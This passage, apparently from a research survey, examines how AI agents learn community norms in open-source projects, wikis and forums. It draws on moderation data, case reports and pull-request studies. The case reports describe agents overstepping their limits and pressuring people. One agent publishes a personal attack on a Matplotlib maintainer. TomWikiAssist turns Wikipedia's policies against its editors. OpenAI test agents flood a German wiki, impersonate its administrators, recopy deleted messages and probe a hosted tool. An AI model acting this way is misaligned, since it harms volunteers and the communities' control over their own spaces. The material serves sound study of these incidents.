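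That analysis also covered 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists on the same forum, where the message stating the rules had the opposite effect and reduced newcomer comments by 65.5%. The sample was small, and the message in these sessions was longer and included instructions for people with scientific qualifications, which might have made others feel unwelcome.

Matias could observe only people who commented. Reading the rules may have led some people to behave better and others to join or stay away, and the experiment can't separate these effects. The experiment also tested people, and its results may not apply to agents. An agent may never load the part of a page where such a message appears, or its operator may have told it to post regardless.

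### What an outsider can and cannot read

The table lists the main public traces of a norm and some of their limits.

| Trace | What it can reveal | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Closed pull requests and review comments | What maintainers turned away or wanted changed | The reason for closing, which maintainers often don't give |
| Reverted wiki edits | Which changes other editors rejected | Bad edits that nobody noticed |
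| Removed posts and removal notices | Where moderators step in, and sometimes why | The text of the post, unless somebody copied it in time |
| Discussion pages and mailing lists | Unwritten conventions, exceptions and disagreements | Anything members settled in private |
| Old versions of rule files | When a rule appeared and what prompted it | Norms that nobody has written down |
| Essays and informal guides | What some members think others should do | Whether anyone enforces it |
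| Accepted contributions | What members let through | Whether they approved of it or missed a problem |

Communities make some of their most important decisions in private channels. Apache discourages these channels, but its projects have private mailing lists for matters such as breaches of the code of conduct and votes on new committers, who can change the code directly. An outsider can see that somebody became a committer, but not what persuaded the others or who else they turned down.

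A community's records don't show the people who never tried to contribute. Some may have read the rules and realised that their idea didn't fit, and others may have seen how members treated beginners and gone elsewhere. A forum may therefore have few removals because its members know its norms well, or because it has frightened off everyone who doesn't.

### The bias of learning only from sanctions

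Counting sanctions can mislead someone trying to learn a community's norms, because the count depends on how many people do something, how often moderators notice, and how often they then act. Suppose 1,000 people each post a joke on a forum, and moderators notice half of the jokes and remove a fifth of those. Another 10 people post someone's home address, and moderators remove every one. The record will contain 100 removals for jokes and 10 for addresses. Jokes would seem to be the much bigger offence, although moderators removed only 10% of them and all of the addresses.

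To correct for this, an agent needs to know what moderators left alone as well as what they removed, in realistic proportions. Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained their classifiers on equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, which made the subreddits easier to compare but, as they acknowledge, doesn't resemble a real forum. If moderators removed 50 of every 1,000 comments on a forum, a classifier that judged 71% of each kind correctly would catch about 36 of the 50 but also flag about 276 of the 950 acceptable ones. An agent that held back every flagged comment would be wrong nearly nine times out of ten.

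Norms that nobody breaks are even harder to recover. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call them "passive norms" and give the example of a subreddit that would object to spoilers for a television show, but where nobody has posted one. The subreddit's record of removed posts would contain no spoilers, and a classifier trained on that record would probably let them through.

Records also go out of date. Someone who knew what Wikipedia accepted from newcomers in early 2006 would have had a poor idea of what it accepted a year later.

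These gaps matter especially for agents, because agents can do things that people rarely did. Before agents, hardly anyone could have opened pull requests as fast as they arrived in the burst at Kyverno, so a project's older records may contain no objection to that pace. The maintainers would still object, and an agent might have worked that out from other evidence, such as how long earlier pull requests had waited for a reply.

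## Case reports: agents in software projects, wikis and forums

A closed pull request or deleted post seldom shows what its sender was trying to do, or whether a person was directing it. But maintainers, editors, reporters and some operators have described a handful of conflicts from 2025 and 2026 in detail. Their accounts make it possible to ask what each place was for, where an agent could have found that out, what the agent did, how members responded, and how much of the agent's behaviour was the operator's doing.

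### Matplotlib: a task kept for newcomers

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to open a pull request for one of Matplotlib's "good first issues", which Willison describes as a minor potential performance improvement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model use a computer and online accounts for days at a time. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer Matplotlib maintainer, closed the pull request. He wrote that, according to the discussion of the issue, the task was meant for human contributors.

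Before it started, the agent could have checked the contributing guide and the discussion under the issue. The guide did not yet warn against AI-generated pull requests for good first issues, but the project already required a human in the loop, which ruled out autonomous contributions to any issue. The discussion was the better place to learn why this particular issue was off limits. Shambaugh later told the agent that either source would have given it both the answer and the reasons. That seems to overstate slightly what the guide covered, but even a quick reading of it should have stopped the agent.

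The agent replied with a link to a 1,100-word blog post that accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping. "Judge the code, not the coder," it wrote, adding that his prejudice was hurting the project. Shambaugh had closed the pull request to keep the task for a beginner, not because of the code's quality, so the agent's argument didn't address his reason. Many open-source developers would still agree with judging the code, not the coder, as a general principle.

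Shambaugh answered that speed was only one of the project's goals, which also included trust, limiting the burden on reviewers and bringing in new programmers. A personal attack would normally have led to an immediate ban, but he held back because nobody had dealt with such a case before. He said the agent should first have asked for an explanation if it disagreed with a decision. He held whoever had deployed it responsible for its conduct.

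The agent then published an apology, but it left the attack online and went on sending code to other projects. A person's apology is some evidence that they will behave better next time, but MJ Rathbun started each session with only the memory stored in its files. An apology could therefore affect its later behaviour only if the agent or someone else also changed those files.

### How much MJ Rathbun's operator steered

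Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. As Shambaugh recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator called the agent a kind of "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Its job was to find bugs in such projects, fix them and open pull requests. It also had to keep a blog so that the operator could follow its work without getting messages. When the agent messaged the operator about a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

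The operator denied ordering the attack or seeing the post before it went up. Read literally, one line of the statement means that the operator did tell the agent what to say, but the surrounding lines suggest a missing "not". When the agent reported that people were angry, the operator told it only to "act more professional".

The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It included the description "scientific programming God" and instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down when right. Another instruction was to read the documentation and check the context before asking for help, which is close to what Shambaugh recommended afterwards. But the file had nothing about accepting a project's decisions. Its one firm rule was not to be obnoxious or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". Shambaugh was surprised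 by how tame the file was. It had none of the elaborate tricks that people usually need to make a model misbehave.

He considered three explanations for the attack.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence he gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without direction | 75% | The pull request, attack and apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity. The research and long posts appeared too fast for a person. The operator's own writing looks quite different. |
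| The operator ordered or approved the post | 20% | Nobody can verify the operator's story. The operator could have sent messages throughout the 59 hours, and waited six days to come forward. |
| A person was posing as an agent | 5% | No such attack had happened before. One early study estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. |

The activity data that Shambaugh published on The Shamblog put the attack 8 hours into the 59-hour stretch of activity. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, which is good evidence that a person wasn't typing everything. The data are much less useful for choosing between the first two explanations, because a private message from the operator would leave no trace on GitHub. The odds are Shambaugh's own estimate, and although his judgement was careful, he was the target of the attack.

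Even if the agent acted without direction, it is unclear who made it so combative. Instructions in the file invited the agent to rewrite it, and the operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Some lines contain mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, while others read as if a model did. The operator may have written a belligerent file and stopped paying attention, or the agent may have gradually made the file belligerent through its own edits. Shambaugh suspects a mixture. Either way, the operator had told the agent to handle maintainers by itself, which removed the most obvious chance for a person to stop the post.

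An operator can switch an agent off, although the agent later argued in a comment that an operator can do little to correct one beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh could ask for the agent to be switched off only because its operator had chosen to come forward. He did so once they were in contact, and the account stopped being active on GitHub.

### TomWikiAssist: quoting the rules at Wikipedia's editors

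In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting and created several new ones, including one about Long Bets, a site for long-term wagers. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, that article was a competent summary that could have passed a casual check. On 6 March, volunteers who review new articles flagged the writing as AI-generated. The agent soon told them that it was built with Anthropic's Claude model and ran on OpenClaw. It put a notice saying so on its user page and promised to take responsibility for the accuracy of what it added.

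Wikipedia's volunteers try to give readers reliable summaries of published sources, and they have to be able to check one another's work. Two written rules applied to the TomWikiAssist account. One already prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch, and editors adopted a broader rule later that month. The other allows bots only if the operator discloses them and the community approves. An editor blocked TomWikiAssist, which had no approval. Its disclosure was honest but came after the articles. The approval requirement lets editors judge a bot's task before it makes edits they might have to clean up.

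Another editor had also posted text designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent had stopped posting. Within a week, the editor who had blocked the account asked on its discussion page what the agent had been for. Blocked accounts can usually still edit that page, and the agent answered at length, volunteering its supposed operator's full name. When an editor posted the text again, it had no effect. That editor later found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in the meantime.

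The agent then drafted a complaint about the editors' conduct. It cited the civility policy because an editor had called it a "clanker", a slur for robots. It also cited the harassment policy over the attempt to silence it, and the rule against personal attacks over questions about who ran it. The block prevented it from filing the complaint formally, so it asked any uninvolved editor to do so.

All of these policies exist, and the complaint about the insult had some merit, since name-calling can sour a discussion whoever the target is. But the policies are meant to help people build an encyclopedia together, and the agent used them against volunteers who were trying to find out whether it should be there at all. Its argument about personal attacks was the weakest, because it claimed to defend the privacy of a person it had just named, unprompted, on a site that strictly protects its users'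 real identities.

Human editors do this too. Wikipedians call using the wording of a policy to defeat its purpose "wikilawyering". An agent can do it with little effort because it can find and quote every relevant policy within seconds. In this case, the editors ended the argument by removing the account's access to its own discussion page.

The agent then wrote about the block on a blog, conceding that it was fair but portraying the editors as hostile and leaving out its own complaint. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's objection to questions about whether it was "real enough to have made those choices". For Wikipedia, who would take responsibility for the articles mattered much more than whether the agent had really chosen its subjects.

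Gizmodo reports that the agent's operator called the ban an "overreaction" and admitted that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. The blog posts are therefore poor evidence of what the agent would have done unprompted. It is less clear whether he had any part in the complaint.

Wikipedia's editors had been debating how to protect the site from agents since mid-February. Some thought an existing rule against bot-like editing already covered them. Others pointed out that editors used to be able to recognise bots by their speed and volume, but an agent can edit at a human pace, as TomWikiAssist had done. Some wondered whether TomWikiAssist was an agent, and one editor replied that the answer wouldn't change what they should do. That is reasonable when deciding whether to block an account, but anyone studying how agents behave needs to know whether the account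 was run by one. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, which had ignored their warnings.

### Wikis used for something else

In the spring of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on research questions filled a German-language programming wiki with messages to one another about the tests. DseWiki (Deutsches Software Entwickler Wiki) is open for anyone to edit and was nearly dormant by then. The messages, posted over about two months, had nothing to do with the wiki's purpose, whereas MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist had at least done the kind of work that their communities did. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch* reports about 18,000 messages in total, and Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* reports more than 15,000 edits.

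An administrator started deleting the messages in June, but the agents wrote new ones faster than the administrator could remove them. Deleting 18,000 messages at ten seconds each would take 50 hours. Some of the agents also posed as one of the site's administrators, which would have made it harder for others to know whose edits to trust.

The site's name alone made its purpose fairly obvious, and a written rule against using it as a message board probably wouldn't have helped. Deleting a page is about the clearest way for a wiki's members to show that something doesn't belong there, but *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (medianet, 2026) reports that the agents responded by making copies of their messages. They may well have had all the information they needed about the wiki's purpose and given it no weight. In the Matplotlib case, by contrast, an agent could have misread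 the "good first issue" label.

OpenAI set the tests, but probably did not want this behaviour. Sydney von Arx, one of four researchers who uncovered the messages, thought it extremely unlikely that the company did. OpenAI described the incident as misalignment, meaning that an AI system fails to follow human intentions. The messages stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site, and the researchers infer that staff found out and shut the agents down. The wiki's volunteers could delete pages but could not shut the agents down themselves. NDTV dates the end of the activity to 22 June, but OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement only after Reuters reported the story in September.

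Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher received close to 30 edits between May and July. Thirty edits would hardly be noticed on Wikipedia, but one person may have to find and remove them all on a site like this.

After such reports, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, searched its records. On 5 October 2026 it announced that it had found edits by agents that it believed OpenAI had operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length. Almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, the areas wikis set aside for practice, and none were on pages that general readers would see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation considered these potentially malicious. Nobody had asked the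 community to approve a bot. Agents had also tried and failed to break into a note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts for the community. The Foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

Sandboxes exist so that people can practise before they work on an article. If the agents were never going to work on one, they were using the sandbox for the wrong reason, even though edits there are permitted and keep experiments away from readers.

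The agents had also sent millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's servers and hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service for Wikidata, its free database of facts. The Foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May, but has not established that the agents caused it. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment (*Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026).

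Most readers would have noticed very little of this. The work fell on the volunteer editors and security staff who have to detect and undo such activity, and the Foundation complained about how much effort it took just to find out who was responsible. At a minimum, it wants site owners to be able to recognise AI systems easily and choose how those systems use their services. In Ostrom's terms, it is asking for a boundary, since a community can't decide whom to admit unless it can identify newcomers.

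### Undisclosed AI comments on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum that had about 3.8 million members in 2025, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. If a comment changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models to measure how persuasive the comments were, without telling the forum. The forum's rules banned bots and undisclosed AI-generated text, so in this case the norm was written down and easy to find.

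Some of the comments described invented personal experiences. One account posed as a rape survivor and another as a trauma counsellor. For some replies, a model first guessed traits such as the other person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members in late April. The moderators also complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university formally warned the lead researcher but did not block the paper, which the researchers later decided not to publish. Reddit banned the researchers' accounts and announced that it would make legal demands.

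The researchers directed the agents throughout and said they had checked every comment before posting it, so no agent had acted autonomously or misunderstood the rules. They admitted breaking the rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so, and that a realistic test required people not to know about it. The moderators objected that people do not come to the forum to debate with AI or take part in experiments.

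The case is still useful for thinking about agents because the forum's reward is so visible. Members give a delta to someone who they believe has argued with them honestly, so a comment that wins one with an invented life story defeats the purpose of the exchange. An agent that looked only at the deltas might miss this and conclude that the forum exists to change as many minds as possible. In a draft of their paper, the researchers reported that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones, but where comments relied on invented life stories, a higher rate only means that they defeated that purpose more often.

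### What a case can establish

A single well-documented case can prove that something is possible. Before February 2026, a maintainer could reasonably have doubted that an agent would respond to a closed pull request with a public attack. Case reports also record the order of events, which a count of blocked accounts would not. TomWikiAssist, for example, was open about being an AI agent when editors first questioned it, and became combative only after it was blocked.

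Cases are much less useful for estimating how often such things happen. An agent that reads the discussion of an issue, sees that the task is for beginners and moves on leaves no trace to report. Nobody is likely to write an article about an agent that makes a sound contribution and answers the reviewer politely. Five widely reported conflicts could therefore have come from a few hundred agents or a few million.

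Milder failures also get less attention than dramatic ones. Willison mentions in passing that in December 2025 AI Village, another project that ran agents, had been sending prominent open-source developers time-wasting "acts of kindness". Other volunteers may have received something similar and just deleted it.

Several of the agents were also unusually easy to notice. MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist kept public blogs, and roughly half of the accounts on DseWiki had names that referred to OpenAI. The Wikipedian worries more about an agent that edits quietly and never discloses that it is an agent. Such an agent could do more damage than TomWikiAssist without appearing in a case report. The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. Within a week of the first report on DseWiki, researchers searching for more traces of the agents had found them on at least 12 other sites.

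Accounts of these cases can be wrong. Ars Technica, a technology news site, withdrew an article about MJ Rathbun because its reporter had used AI and published made-up quotations from Shambaugh, as Shambaugh explains on The Shamblog. Operators' accounts of what they told their agents are even harder to check.

A single case also has nothing to compare it with. Nobody knows whether MJ Rathbun would have published its attack if its file had lacked the line about not standing down, or whether a plainer contributing guide would have kept it away from the issue. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so it is unclear which model wrote the post. To find out what made the difference, somebody would have to run the same agent many times and change one thing at a time.

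## Repository data: what happens to the code that agents submit

Researchers have collected pull requests in bulk to find out how maintainers usually respond to agents' code. For *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) searched GitHub for traces that five coding agents leave. Devin opens pull requests from its own account. A proposed change is held in a branch, a separate copy of the code, and OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor normally put their names at the start of the branch's name. Anthropic's Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as a co-author.

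By 22 June 2025 these searches had found 456,535 pull requests, about 90% of them from Codex, which had been released five weeks earlier. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) extended the collection to 1 August 2025, bringing it to 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories.

Only 33,596 of these (3.6%) went to projects with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. The full collection includes abandoned and single-author repositories, according to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026). In a single-author repository, a merge may just mean that the operator accepted their own agent's work. Most studies therefore use only the popular projects.

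Many of the agents in AIDev were invited. Copilot, for example, starts work when a maintainer assigns it an issue (*Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, 2026). AIDev's five searches would probably have missed an uninvited agent like MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw. The dataset is therefore much better evidence of how projects treat agents their own members use than of how they treat a stranger's agent.

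### Do maintainers accept agents' work less often?

Li and colleagues compared 7,122 agent pull requests with 6,628 that showed no sign of an agent. Both sets came from the same projects, each with at least 500 stars. Maintainers merged 76.8% of the human pull requests but only 38.2% to 65.3% of the agents', depending on the agent. For documentation changes, however, they merged 88.6% of Codex's and 76.5% of people's.

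Later studies of the extended collection produced quite different figures. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covered all 33,596 pull requests in the more popular projects and found that maintainers had merged 71.5%. About two-thirds of the pull requests came from Codex, so the overall rate mostly reflects one agent. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) left out pull requests that were still open.

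| Who wrote the pull request | Merged, 500+ stars, June 2025 (Li and colleagues) | Merged, 100+ stars, August 2025 (Ehsani and colleagues) | Merged, leaving out open ones (Nakashima and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | not counted | 82.6% |
| Codex | 65.3% | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 59.0% | 71.3% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 65.2% | 74.6% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 53.8% | 55.5% |
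| Copilot | 38.2% | 43.0% | 55.0% |

In the last column, Codex is ahead of people. Leaving out open pull requests explains only part of this, because leaving them out of the June 2025 figures would still put Codex at about 75% and people at about 83%. The choice of projects may explain some of the rest. As Ghaleb (2026) points out in *AgenTag*, the human pull requests in AIDev come only from projects with more than 500 stars. The agents' pull requests also come from smaller projects, which may be less demanding.

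*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a rate for Copilot that is higher again, at 68.0%. Its sample included only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in projects with permissive licences. An acceptance rate for "AI agents" therefore means very little without a description of the sample. The fairest comparison is probably by Watanabe and colleagues, cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). They compared Claude Code's pull requests with human ones from the same authors and projects, and found that maintainers merged Claude Code's less often.

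The median time to merge a pull request also varied widely, from 18 minutes for Codex to 3.9 hours for people and 17.2 hours for Copilot. A quick merge could mean that the change was simple, that the operator was also the maintainer, or that nobody looked closely. Li and colleagues found no recorded review for 58.2% of the agents' pull requests and 75.3% of people's, so a merge is often weak evidence that a reviewer thought the change fitted the project.

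### Faulty code and unwanted work

Maintainers refuse some pull requests because the code doesn't work, and others because they don't want the change, already have it, or can't review it in that form. Only the second kind of refusal is likely to show that an agent missed a norm. Ehsani and colleagues could classify 562 of the 600 unmerged agent pull requests in their study, because the rest had become inaccessible.

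| Why the pull request failed | Number |
|---|---|
| Nobody gave it a meaningful review | 228 |
| Another pull request already covered the work | 142 |
| It failed the project's automated checks | 99 |
| The code was incorrect or incomplete | 34 |
| Maintainers did not want the change | 24 |
| It contained only setup or test material | 13 |
| The agent did not follow a reviewer's instructions | 9 |
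| The description misunderstood the task | 7 |
| Reviewers had concerns about licensing or ownership | 4 |
| It targeted the wrong branch | 2 |

Of the 334 pull requests that failed for an identifiable reason, 133 (40%) had faulty code and 201 (60%) had some other problem. But 60% is too high an estimate of missed norms. An agent can often avoid duplicating work by searching the open pull requests first, but in one of the "duplicates" a maintainer had combined several changes into one. Some of the setup and test pull requests were never meant to be merged. Excluding the duplicates and the setup and test pull requests leaves 46, or 14% of the 334. Some of the failed automated checks also involve missed norms, because these checks often enforce a project's formatting rules as well as testing whether the code works.

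Estimates of why agents' pull requests are refused are uncertain because projects often don't explain their decisions. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) looked only at pull requests on which a person had commented, and still could not find a reason for 33.1% of 353 refusals. Another 35.7% were clear technical failures, and 31.2% were refused for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity.

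Maintainers often give no reason for refusing a pull request, whether it came from an agent or a person. In the sample that Nakashima and colleagues read, 69.0% of the agents' refused pull requests had no explanation, compared with 62.4% of people's. Maintainers gave AI involvement as the main reason for refusing only one of the 545 from agents. They refused eight of the agents' pull requests, and none of the 109 from people, because they were too large to review, but these numbers are too small to conclude much from the difference.

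Some pull requests failed for reasons other than a maintainer's decision. Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without activity, and inactivity accounted for about a third of its failed pull requests. One person who had tried out Copilot called the pull request "just an experiment". *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 failed bug fixes to problems on the AI provider's side, including one where Copilot had reached its usage limit.

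Neither Ehsani's categories nor Nakashima's include taking a task that a project had reserved for someone else. A researcher classifying MJ Rathbun's pull request to Matplotlib would have had to put it under something like "unwanted", along with features nobody had asked for.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough to merge

Developers of coding agents often measure progress with automated tests, which run the new code and check its results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared these tests with human judgement.

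In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It could not see the original developers' tests, and 38% of its attempts passed them. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four included too few tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation and three broke formatting or similar rules. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a pull request that had passed the tests, while the tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average.

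The reviewers did not maintain those projects, and they knew that an AI had written the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) corrected both problems. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told where they came from. Five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 wrote the changes, which covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real issues with automated tests.

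The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore counted 68% as a full score. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

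Some of the rejected changes had real faults that the tests missed. Others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's standards. Missed norms therefore explain part of the gap between passing the tests and being acceptable, though METR's published summary doesn't give the exact share. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the number of acceptable changes hardly rose, but many more of the failures were only about code quality. As agents get better at making code work, a project's own standards could account for more of the remaining refusals.

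METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors can normally revise a change after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems, and the models are now more than a year old.

### Do agents follow the written rules?

Projects write down some of the standards that tests miss, so researchers can check directly whether code meets them. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turns the contributor documentation of 12 projects into 823 rules that a program can check. One rule, from the web framework Django, requires developers to test true-or-false values with a particular command. An agent's fix passed all of Django's tests but broke this rule by using a different command.

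Four recent models, each run in two different agent programs, attempted 500 tasks. They usually fixed the problem but broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. They had been told where to find the documentation and to read it first, but they looked for the rules in only 28.9% of runs. Putting all the rules in one local file raised compliance by less than nine percentage points on average, so finding the rules was not the only difficulty.

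General good practice would not have helped much either, because only 12 of the 823 rules closely resembled a rule in another project. Django requires an issue number in the message that describes a change, while Flask, another web framework, forbids one. The test may be somewhat harsh, because it applies rules from current documentation to tasks from older versions of the code. An agent that copied the surrounding style could break a rule that didn't exist when people wrote that code. The test also leaves out all unwritten norms and any written rule that calls for judgement.

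In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents follow projects' rules about AI contributions. They gave four agents 106 issues from 49 projects and at first didn't mention that the projects had such rules. The agents opened the relevant file in 12 of 347 runs. The researchers then quoted the rule in the agents' instructions and, in a separate test, pointed out a violation and asked the agent to correct it. The ranges below run from the worst agent to the best.

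| What the rule required | Followed without help | Followed when quoted | Violations corrected when pointed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not contributing, because the project bans AI contributions | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclosing the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Running certain checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leaving a step to a person | 0% | too few cases | 0–33% |

Agents were much better at adding something to their work than at declining to do it, which would have meant disobeying the person who had asked for the fix. The test also counted a finished change with a description as a contribution, even though the agent hadn't sent it to anyone. An agent could reasonably write the code and let the user decide whether to submit it, but it should at least mention the ban. Each percentage for bans comes from about 30 runs, and even 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate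 of up to 11.6%.

### Disclosure in real projects

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected 281 AI policies, nearly half of which require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Nobody seems to have measured how many contributors comply. That would require knowing who had used AI without relying on their disclosures.

*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* reports that in eight scientific Python projects that all ask about AI in their pull request form, the median project had an AI disclosure on 4.56% of its pull requests from January to September 2026. Among 11 quantum computing projects, three of which ask, the median was 0.43%. In a survey of quantum software users, 715 of the 917 people who answered a question about AI use said they used it for their quantum work. The survey covers different people and many tasks besides code,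 so the comparison is only suggestive, but the gap is large enough that a lot of AI use probably goes undisclosed.

Some projects tell coding agents not to credit AI in commit messages, the notes attached to each saved change. In a census of the instruction files that projects write for these agents, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that among projects with rules for commit messages, 7.4% forbade crediting AI and 3.5% required it. An agent that leaves its name out of a commit message may therefore be following the project's rules.

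Missing disclosures also distort the comparison between agents and people. Ghaleb found that at least 5% of the supposedly human pull requests in AIDev mentioned an agent's help, and others may have had help without mentioning it. Ghaleb also trained a program that distinguished agents' pull requests from people's fairly well, mainly by the descriptions of the changes. But *Agent or Human?* (2026) cautions that such detectors look more useful in tests than they are in practice, and that only disclosure can establish which changes an agent wrote.

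### After the merge

A revert is one sign that a merged change turned out badly. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, a rate 32% lower than for people's commits. This is some evidence against the idea that agents' accepted code is usually worse. But people may give agents easier tasks, and bad changes aren't reverted if nobody notices them.

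A merge does not show that the agent met the project's standards without help. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests, and in 56 of them reviewers had asked for revisions or changed the code themselves. These changes commonly added missing tests or brought the work into line with local conventions. The researchers had no data on how much time this took, so a merge that took a maintainer an evening counts the same as one that took a minute.

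Merge rates also leave out what a project wanted besides the code. If an agent correctly solves a good first issue and a maintainer merges the fix, AIDev records a success. Researchers would need data on whether beginners still found suitable tasks and came back afterwards to tell if the project was better off.

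## Interviews and first-hand accounts: what maintainers and moderators want to protect

Researchers have asked the people who run projects, wikis and forums what they value, and some maintainers have written about their own experience. These accounts are the most direct evidence of implicit purposes. A merged pull request, for example, doesn't show whether the maintainer enjoyed reviewing it or hoped that its author would stay.

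### Losing contact with contributors

At EuroPython 2026, a conference on the Python programming language, fifteen maintainers of scientific Python and Linux projects talked for more than two hours about AI tools. pyOpenSci, a group that supports scientific Python software, ran the discussion as a pilot for a larger study. Wasser (2026) writes in *When the Human Disappears* that the conversation kept returning to the loss of human connection, although the organisers had expected to hear about the time it takes to review AI-assisted code.

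The maintainers described the joy of helping someone fix a bug they had found and get the fix merged. Reviewing beginners' code has always taken time, but it also let maintainers get to know and train a person. Reviewing an agent's code doesn't offer that reward, which may be why the loss of contact bothered these maintainers more than the code itself.

Some contributors who use AI never realise that they need to talk to the maintainers, which Wasser calls "false empowerment". Suspicion also hurts people who do want to talk. One maintainer suspected that a contributor was an agent, pressed them about it and found that they were a person.

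The organisers had expected a different topic, so they probably didn't steer the group towards this one. But in a group, one person's story prompts similar ones. Wasser's article covers only "the human side" of the discussion, so it is weak evidence about how much the maintainers also worried about bad code. Some maintainers refused to use the tools, and others had fully embraced them.

### Training the next maintainers

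Google Summer of Code offers newcomers a stipend to work on open-source projects with volunteer mentors, and some newcomers later become mentors themselves. Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 of the programme's mentors and administrators in June and July 2026 for *Mentorship, Interrupted*. They chose the interviewees from 132 questionnaire respondents to include a range of attitudes to AI. Five were positive, four negative and six neutral.

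Mentors used to judge newcomers' understanding by the work they submitted. One mentor accepted an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the applicant couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer. Some mentors now watch applicants write code over a shared screen, but this checking leaves less time for teaching. One organisation left the programme because it could no longer handle the work. Organisers of unitaryHACK, a community hackathon, report a similar shift from mentoring to checking, according to *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*.

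Mentors had also been learning from these exchanges. One said that debugging with a newcomer had "helped me grow along with my contributor". *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied a mailing list for mentors, where one person said they had enjoyed reviewing first attempts, mistakes included, but now felt "like we are doing free work for robots".

These worries were more than a general dislike of AI. Two of the three mentors with the most positive attitudes also complained, one about a 5,000-line pull request and the other about applicants who let AI finish a beginner's task and then claimed to have understood it. One of the two most negative mentors used GitHub Copilot to review large changes because it caught subtle bugs better than people did. An agent that sorted maintainers into supporters and opponents of AI would misread each of these mentors. Xing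 and colleagues didn't interview any newcomers, who might disagree with the mentors about how much they had learned.

### What forum moderators and wiki editors value

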